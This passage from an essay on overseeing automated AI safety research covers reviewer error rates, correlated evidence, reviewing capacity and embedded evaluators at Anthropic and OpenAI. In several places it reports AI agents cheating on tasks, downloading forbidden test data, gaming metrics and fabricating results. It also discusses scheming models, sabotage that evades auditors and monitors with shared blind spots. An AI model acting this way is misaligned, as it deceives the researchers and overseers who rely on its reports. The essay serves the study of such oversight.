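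Carlsmith also expects help from outside the field. Companies that want AI to do biology or improve their own models need to know whether the AI's work is good, so they have a commercial reason to solve much of the same problem. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* similarly argues that safety research doesn't differ drastically from other research, though it recognises that nobody can safely test a technique on superintelligence.

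Carlsmith's disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is narrower than it first appears. He accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, which is one of the two tasks that most concern them. They disagree about how much of the estimate experiments can settle, and neither side has measured this.

One way to avoid the problem is to test fixes on benchmarks chosen in advance instead of relying on open-ended human judgement, as Chen and colleagues did in the August experiment. They contrast this work with the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. But somebody still had to judge whether the benchmarks captured the failure, and methods that teams developed on a single benchmark transferred poorly.

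A commenter who works on testing AI systems in the physical world, responding to the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online, also thinks the hard part is smaller than they suggest. Engineers can list the kinds of situation that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover, and keep searching for kinds they have missed. This makes it easier to check whether a system behaves acceptably across many situations, but it doesn't establish that the tests are relevant to alignment, or that a system would behave the same way if it didn't detect that people were measuring it.

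### How many errors reviewers catch

It is fairer to compare agents' work with human research than with perfection, and human reviewers miss most of the major errors in human research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 percent did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly.

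Published AI research also contains many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker on 2,500 papers from leading AI venues and found an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. More than half were in mathematics or formulas, but the count also included minor faults such as wrong cross-references.

AI-written papers can have more basic problems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of one automated system in which five of twelve experiments failed and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. AI reviewers don't reliably reject such work. In another study the paper cites, they accepted up to 82 percent of fabricated papers under the conditions most favourable to the fabricator.

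In a small experiment reported in *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an AI-written paper about an agent's work on predicting how mutations affect proteins. They then gave eight reviewers an hour each to find the errors.

| What reviewers had | Reviewers | Problems reported | Reports matching a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper and the code | 4 | 21 | 1 |
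| The same, plus the full research record and an AI audit agent | 4 | 33 | 14 |

Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, and the team was testing its own tool. Some of the other reports may also have described real problems that nobody had planted. Still, the difference is large. The planted errors misrepresented results in the code or the agent's logs, which suits an audit agent that can search both. The study doesn't test how well people notice when the wrong experiment was run.

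Audit agents working alone also did well when they had a good record of the research. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from their system's work on classifying stars and altered 25 to make the results look better. The best auditor scored 0.965 on a scale where 1 means flagging every altered claim and nothing else. Without the research record, it scored 0.268, less than the 0.67 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

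Errors are also harder to catch when the record is poorly organised. A different agent's messier files contained a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate it. Queen and colleagues removed that warning from the agent's report, and all three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

An audit agent also found an error nobody had planted. In an earlier run, the research agent had downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. Queen and colleagues repeated the work from a copy saved before the download, with stricter controls.

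*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found a similar benefit from full records. It used an AI checker to look for data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the research too early and inflates the results. The checker was right 45.5 percent of the time when it had only the paper, no better than chance, and 80 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. For selective reporting of the best results, its accuracy rose from 53.5 to 70 percent.

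A company's staff can check automated research by searching the full record of the agent's work, but an outside researcher often has only the published paper. If companies keep these records private, a larger and more varied field could still be poor at catching errors in the companies' research.

Missing information seems especially hard to detect. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several frontier models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors by objecting to more things.

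Omissions are a serious weakness for safety research. A safety assessment could leave out the one situation in which a model would deceive people, even if every statement in it were true. A person can check whether an AI reviewer's objection is right, but has nothing specific to check when the reviewer reports that nothing is missing.

Reviewers also struggle with interpretation. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students. AI reviewers caught technical errors that people often overlooked, but were worse at judging what the statistics meant and how to improve the models. The two found largely different problems, which is a good reason to use both. But AI is weakest at interpretation, and Bowkis and colleagues think people already do that badly.

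Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report that AI-assisted auditors fully identified only 17 percent of the flaws a human had planted in safety research (*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*).

The tests with planted errors can't count the mistakes that no expert would recognise, because somebody had to know what the errors were. To partly address this, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts, with and without AI help, review work that an expert can grade. They also suggest giving agents research problems that people solved only after the model's training data ends. Either would show whether a way of reviewing research leads to the right conclusion, but the results might not carry over to problems that no human has solved.

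### A hundred results that count as three

A safety assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave.

Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50 percent, and each reassuring paper is twice as likely to appear if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would make safety 1,024 times as likely as scheming, so the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the theory behind all ten papers is wrong, in which case they would look equally reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming would then be about 9 percent, and a thousand more papers based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

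Most studies are less closely connected than this. A standard formula from statistics gives the number of independent results that a set of partly related results is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of results, $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors in any two of them, and $n_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of results, is the value of the whole set. This value equals $n$ if the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) and 1 if all the results contain the same error ($\rho = 1$).

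The formula comes from averaging. If the error in each result has a variance (a measure of its spread) of $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ independent results has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Correlated errors cancel out less, which makes the variance of the average $1+(n-1)\rho$ times as large. The effective number is the number of independent results that would give an equally precise average.

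The correlations in this table are only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for alignment research.

| Number of results | Worth if $\rho = 0.05$ | Worth if $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 |

Ten results with a correlation of 0.05 provide about twice as much evidence as a hundred with a correlation of 0.3. Adding more results can never provide more evidence than $1/\rho$ independent results would, where $\rho$ is the correlation. That limit is 20 in the first case and 3.3 in the second. A laboratory that runs ten times as many agents may therefore learn very little more about whether its next model is safe.

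Correlations this high occur among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which made them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. But these judges were answering short questions with known answers. Two research projects can differ in far more ways, so their errors might be less correlated.

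The formula is also too simple for a real assessment because it assumes every pair of results is equally correlated. Bowkis and colleagues note that papers in a group can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

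A commenter on the summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this with the 2008 financial crisis. To estimate how likely mortgages were to default together, banks had used data from years when house prices only rose. When prices fell, the estimates were useless, although the mathematics was correct.

Basing an assessment on a few key papers would make the correlations easier to understand, but if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead produce a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. The more accurate its predictions, the less people would lose by reading only the new studies. However, a mistake present throughout the original research would also appear in the new studies.

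### Different people, same model

If automation lets more people direct research, their different ideas might make errors in that research less correlated. How much this helps depends on where the errors come from.

Suppose two results from the same person and the same model have a correlation of 0.5, with 0.3 coming from the model and 0.2 from the person's choice of questions and methods. A hundred such results would be worth 2.0 independent ones. If a hundred people each directed one project, the correlation would fall to 0.3 and the results would be worth 3.3. If they also used models that had less in common, and the correlation fell to 0.1, the results would be worth 9.2.

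No study seems to have measured these shares for research. The nearest evidence is again about AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the prompt style, training seed or model family didn't eliminate shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. At those rates, ten copies of one model would be equivalent to about 2.3 independent judges, and ten different models to about 3.2.

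Using different models probably helps more when the task is to find problems. In Litvak's test, pooling all the systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93. But AI reviewers still tend to notice the same things. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. AI reviewers overlapped 21 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent for human reviewers. Part of that difference may be because journal editors often choose reviewers with different specialities.

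Adding a new researcher changes much more than writing a new prompt. Someone from another field might choose a different proxy for deception, or question the theory that all ten papers assume. In the April experiment, people kept the agents from settling on the same few ideas by giving them different starting directions. Researchers with varied backgrounds can therefore probably reduce errors from shared methods and assumptions, but they can do little about a blind spot in the model that writes all their code and reads all their transcripts.

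New researchers also have to think differently from one another, or the field could grow a great deal without getting much better at catching its own mistakes. Five hundred who attended the same few training programmes and learned from the same mentors might add less independent judgement than fifty from other fields.

### Trusting the results less

Bowkis and colleagues worry most about overconfidence, but another commenter on their summary expects researchers to give all AI-generated work less weight, because they will notice that some of it is poor without knowing which parts. Millions of AI-generated contributions might then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. The main problem would be that the research is much less useful than its volume suggests.

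If that happens, researchers who can find out which results deserve trust become more valuable, because each result they confirm counts for more. That is a reason to keep hiring people who can check agents' work. But people may discount AI research by the wrong amount, and a company eager to release a model has a motive to discount reassuring results too little.

A fourth commenter has been building a tool to help researchers understand work by many agents. It shows the hypothesis each agent was supposed to test, lets a person repeat an experiment with one click, and lists the assumptions and datasets that projects share. If three projects use the same faulty dataset, a reviewer can see that all three are in doubt. The commenter has not yet found a version good enough to replace working with agents directly.

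## How many people does it take to oversee automated research?

Even with such a tool, people would have a lot to read. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment wrote up 1,601 methods. One person spending half an hour on each would need about 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, to read them all.

Reading the results would also cost far more than producing them. Producing that many methods takes roughly ten 48-hour runs with five agents each, which cost about $16,800 in model use and graphics processors at the prices used earlier. Paying someone $150 an hour to read the results would cost $120,000. A team of five agents produces about 160 methods in two days, or 560 a week if it runs continuously, and a laboratory would need seven full-time readers to keep up.

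Chen and colleagues expected this problem. Each paper needed at least five references and a full account of the data and settings. The system locked the text before training so that an agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. An AI monitor then compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way.

Half an hour may still be too little for the methods that matter most, because methods grew more complex during each run and the later ones tended to score higher. The agents also wrote the papers before they had any results, so someone who reads only the paper learns what the agent planned but not whether it worked.

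Rerunning the experiments is cheap by comparison. Each method trained for about 30 minutes on one processor, so repeating all 1,601 would cost around $2,400 at $3 an hour, plus the cost of scoring. That would show which scores were high by luck, but it wouldn't correct for a badly chosen test, which would give the same misleading result every time.

Having agents redo a whole project is also a weak check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three case studies at Arcadia Impact, where agents often misunderstood the intent of a task when they were trying to raise a metric. Independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failures, so two agents that agree may have made the same mistake.

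### Ways to read less

No laboratory would read everything, so the table shows how long some alternatives would take for the 1,601 methods and what must be true for each to work.

| What people read | Hours | Working weeks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper, for half an hour | 800 | 20 | Readers can recognise an error from the paper |
| A five-minute summary of every paper | 133 | 3.3 | The summaries leave out nothing important |
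| A random sample of 100 papers | 50 | 1.3 | Serious errors are common enough to turn up |
| The top three methods for each failure | 15 | 0.4 | The scores are trustworthy, and nobody will use the other methods |
| Whatever an AI reviewer flags, for an hour each | 113 | 2.8 | The AI reviewer misses little |

A sample is good for estimating how common a problem is. If a share $p$ of the methods have a problem, and a reader notices it in a share $d$ of the cases they see, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is about

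$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

Anthropic confirmed cheating in 2.4 percent of cases. A reader who always recognised cheating would have a better than 90 percent chance of finding an example among 100 papers. If the reader noticed only a third of the cases, about the share of major errors that the 203 human reviewers in the trial found, the chance would be just over half. A sample of 100 papers is nearly useless for catching a single disastrous mistake, because there is only a 6 percent chance that the sample includes it.

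The figure for the AI reviewer assumes that it catches 90 percent of the 39 cheating cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. People would have to investigate 113 flags, and only 35 would be actual cheating, because even a fairly accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. The reviewer would also miss four cases, and people would not know which ones. In the August experiment, the monitors ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have had some of the same blind spots.

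A sensible laboratory would combine these approaches. Reading the top three methods for each failure, the flagged cases and a random sample would take about 178 hours, less than a quarter of the time needed to read everything. Five agents working without a break would then need about 1.6 reviewers instead of seven. But if the number of agents grew tenfold, the laboratory would still have to hire reviewers faster than most safety organisations can.

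### Where the saved time goes

Scientists in other fields already seem to have more ideas and results than they can check. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and the UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research, and many reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

The researchers also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), they spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its work. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones.

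Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that discovery still depends on tasks AI may not yet do well. In biology, that often means laboratory work. Alignment researchers can let agents run many of their experiments, so their backlog is more likely to be finished results that nobody has judged. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence about safety research, and it relies on scientists' own estimates of their time.

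Chat records provide some evidence of how much checking scientists do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for an explanation, a check or a revision. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, which these records wouldn't show.

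For the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often when the request required more expertise. If alignment research is similar, checking will take the most time on the tasks that the fewest people are able to check. Anthropic has reported that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

### Conferences and forums

Research venues had too many papers to review even before agents could run whole projects. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 15,671 submissions to its main track in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, a rise of 38 percent. The field was already growing, so it is unknown how much of the rise came from AI writing tools.

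Reviewers have also turned to AI. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that 21 percent of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another large conference, were written entirely by AI, compared with about 1 percent of the papers. Detectors make mistakes, but these seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. A conference can therefore have enough reviews for every paper and still have too little human checking.

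The venues responded with different rules. ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the content. In October 2025, the computer science section of arXiv, where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, stopped accepting survey articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, told users in March 2025 to spend at least a minute on every 50 words they wrote with AI help, and to leave out anything they hadn't verified.

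At that rate, a 5,000-word post takes at least 100 minutes, which discourages people from posting large amounts of unread text. But a newcomer can spend 100 minutes on a post, sincerely believe it, and still be wrong. The value of rules that make people vouch for work is therefore limited by how well those people can judge it.

### A few coordinators or many contributors

Whether automation concentrates or broadens the field affects how well people can check the work. Twenty coordinators at one company might direct nearly all the agents, or a thousand people in a hundred organisations might each direct a few.

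| | A few coordinators | Many contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Everyone can use the same tests | Groups use different tests, so results are harder to compare |
| Context | Coordinators can see the full record, including failed runs | Outsiders often see only the finished paper |
| Attention | Every extra agent competes for the same few people's time | More people can check, but they also produce more work to check |
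| Blind spots | One wrong assumption can affect every project | Another group may question the assumption |
| Replication | The people who produced a result usually repeat it | Other groups can repeat it with different models and methods |
| Independence | One employer controls everyone's job and access | No single employer does, though many still need access from companies |

The coordinators' biggest advantage is probably context. In the experiment that planted errors in an AI-written paper, reviewers found far more of the errors when they had the full research record and an audit agent. A company can give its coordinators both for every project. It can also set one standard for what counts as a successful test. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that inconsistent methods make evaluations hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives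 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

But context doesn't help the 20 coordinators notice an assumption they all share. They probably talk every day, use the same model and learned from the same few senior people. They also work for a company that loses money if their findings delay a release. A coordinator who doubts a reassuring result may have to persuade a manager who wants to believe it, and can't get the same access anywhere else after resigning.

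Contributors in other organisations can disagree more freely, and their separate checks can add up quickly. If one reviewer finds a third of the errors, and others find errors independently at the same rate, then $m$ reviewers find a share

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^m$$

If each reviewer independently finds a third of the errors, two reviewers together find 56 percent and five find 87 percent. If all five find the same errors, they find only a third. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, since some errors are hard for everyone to find. Adding reviewers probably helps less when they rely on the same AI model.

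A hundred organisations also won't automatically check one another's work, because researchers usually get more credit for new results than for replications. Replication takes much less work with agents, so a student could repeat a small-model experiment over a weekend, but someone still has to fund it and publish routine confirmations as well as surprising failures.

### When another person adds capacity

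Oversight capacity is the amount of research that people able to find its errors can check in a given time:

$$\text{projects checked per week} = \frac{\text{people who can find errors} \times \text{hours each spends checking}}{\text{hours per project}}$$

Suppose 100 people in the field can find serious errors. Each person directs agents that finish one project a week, and also spends ten hours a week checking other projects. Each check takes two hours. The field produces 100 projects a week and can check 500.

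Now 1,000 newcomers arrive, and each of them also finishes a project every week. If none of them can find serious errors, the field produces 1,100 projects but can still check only 500, so more than half go unchecked. If 12 percent of the newcomers can check as well as the original 100, capacity rises to 1,100, just enough to check every project. Broadening the workforce can therefore make the field's research less reliable even if nobody gets worse at checking.

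Someone who can't judge a whole project may still be able to check part of it. A newcomer with an audit agent can rerun the code, compare the numbers in the paper with the logs, and look for test data that leaked into training. Suppose the newcomer goes through 20 projects, two of which contain serious errors, and reports five problems, of which one is real and four are false alarms. An expert who spends half an hour on each report finds one of the two errors in two and a half hours. Reading all 20 projects would take the expert 40 hours.

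This arrangement works as long as the newcomer finds real errors often enough. If all five reports are false alarms, the expert has wasted time on them and may stop reading what that person sends. Newcomers are also least likely to find the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most, such as a test that measures the wrong thing or a situation that a safety assessment leaves out.

Training more people to find those errors takes time from the people who can already do it, and mentors are scarce. If checking a project takes about two hours, an expert who spends five hours a week teaching someone for a year checks about 2.5 fewer projects a week. Once trained, a newcomer who spends ten hours a week on reviews checks five projects a week, which makes up for the lost checks within six months. The training is worthwhile if the newcomer stays in the field and human checking is still useful by then.

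Organisations could also ask contributors to produce less. In the example, capping each newcomer at one project every two and a half weeks would reduce the total to 500 a week, which the original experts could check. Venues could similarly limit submissions per author. But a cap blocks good work along with bad, and it would not affect research that companies never publish.

### Outside evaluators with inside access

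People from other organisations could combine a coordinator's context with an outsider's independence by working inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't assess those by sending the model questions.

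Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that six METR staff have company equipment, desks and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators need expertise in how tests go wrong and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is also working with the non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

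OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. METR plans to test OpenAI's monitoring again and to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what goes on inside models during training.

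| Evaluator | People | Length | Main limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can use staff conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently |
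| Transluce at OpenAI | Unknown | 6 weeks | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
| METR at OpenAI | Unknown | Two planned assessments | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | The same, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

### What the evaluators can tell the public

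Neither company can block a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but a company that controls which evidence the public sees can still make a finding hard to judge.

How much of the evidence outsiders can see depends on the subject, as two of METR's assessments from 2026 show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that its conclusions didn't depend on further redacted information except where the report noted it. In METR's later assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the key evidence, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. Automated research will produce many findings that raise the same concern, because a record that lets outsiders check an experiment can also help a competitor repeat it.

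METR could at least disclose that the redactions mattered, and describe most of what was missing in general terms. It had fewer rights in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI didn't do so, but METR (2026) warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

Apollo and Transluce have negotiated similar rights to explain the limits on their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right as essential to the agreement. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a few people besides OpenAI's managers will see findings that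 the public can't.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

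*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is harsher, arguing that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties this close might have to withdraw from an audit.

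The objection about authority seems right, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily and could end it. The social ties are harder to avoid, because the people who understand these systems well enough to evaluate them mostly know one another. Evaluators with weaker ties would be more independent, but they might also miss more.

### Twelve people, and perhaps thirty

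The public figures for the two companies' arrangements are six evaluators from METR and six from Apollo. If the other three teams at OpenAI also have six members each, the total would be 30, or 2.5 percent of the highest estimate of the number of technical safety researchers in 2025.

Even one narrow question takes these people a long time to answer. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is 27.5 weeks of work for one person, more than it would take to read all 1,601 August papers. METR took no payment from Anthropic for this work.

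The evaluators therefore can't check much of the research themselves. At half an hour a paper, 12 people working full time could read 960 papers a week, and fewer than nine of the August agents would produce that many. The evaluators can do more by testing the company's own checks. If METR plants bad behaviour and a monitor misses it, the company learns something about every project that monitor covers, however many agents are involved. But a monitor that catches the planted problems may still miss kinds that nobody thought to test.

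Independent evaluation could also become concentrated. METR works with both companies, so an error in its methods could affect what the public believes about both. More evaluation groups would reduce that risk, but they would have to recruit from the same small pool as the companies' safety teams, which can usually pay more. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support and fund embedded evaluators. Public funding would help new groups compete for experienced staff and pay for the year or more it may take to train others.
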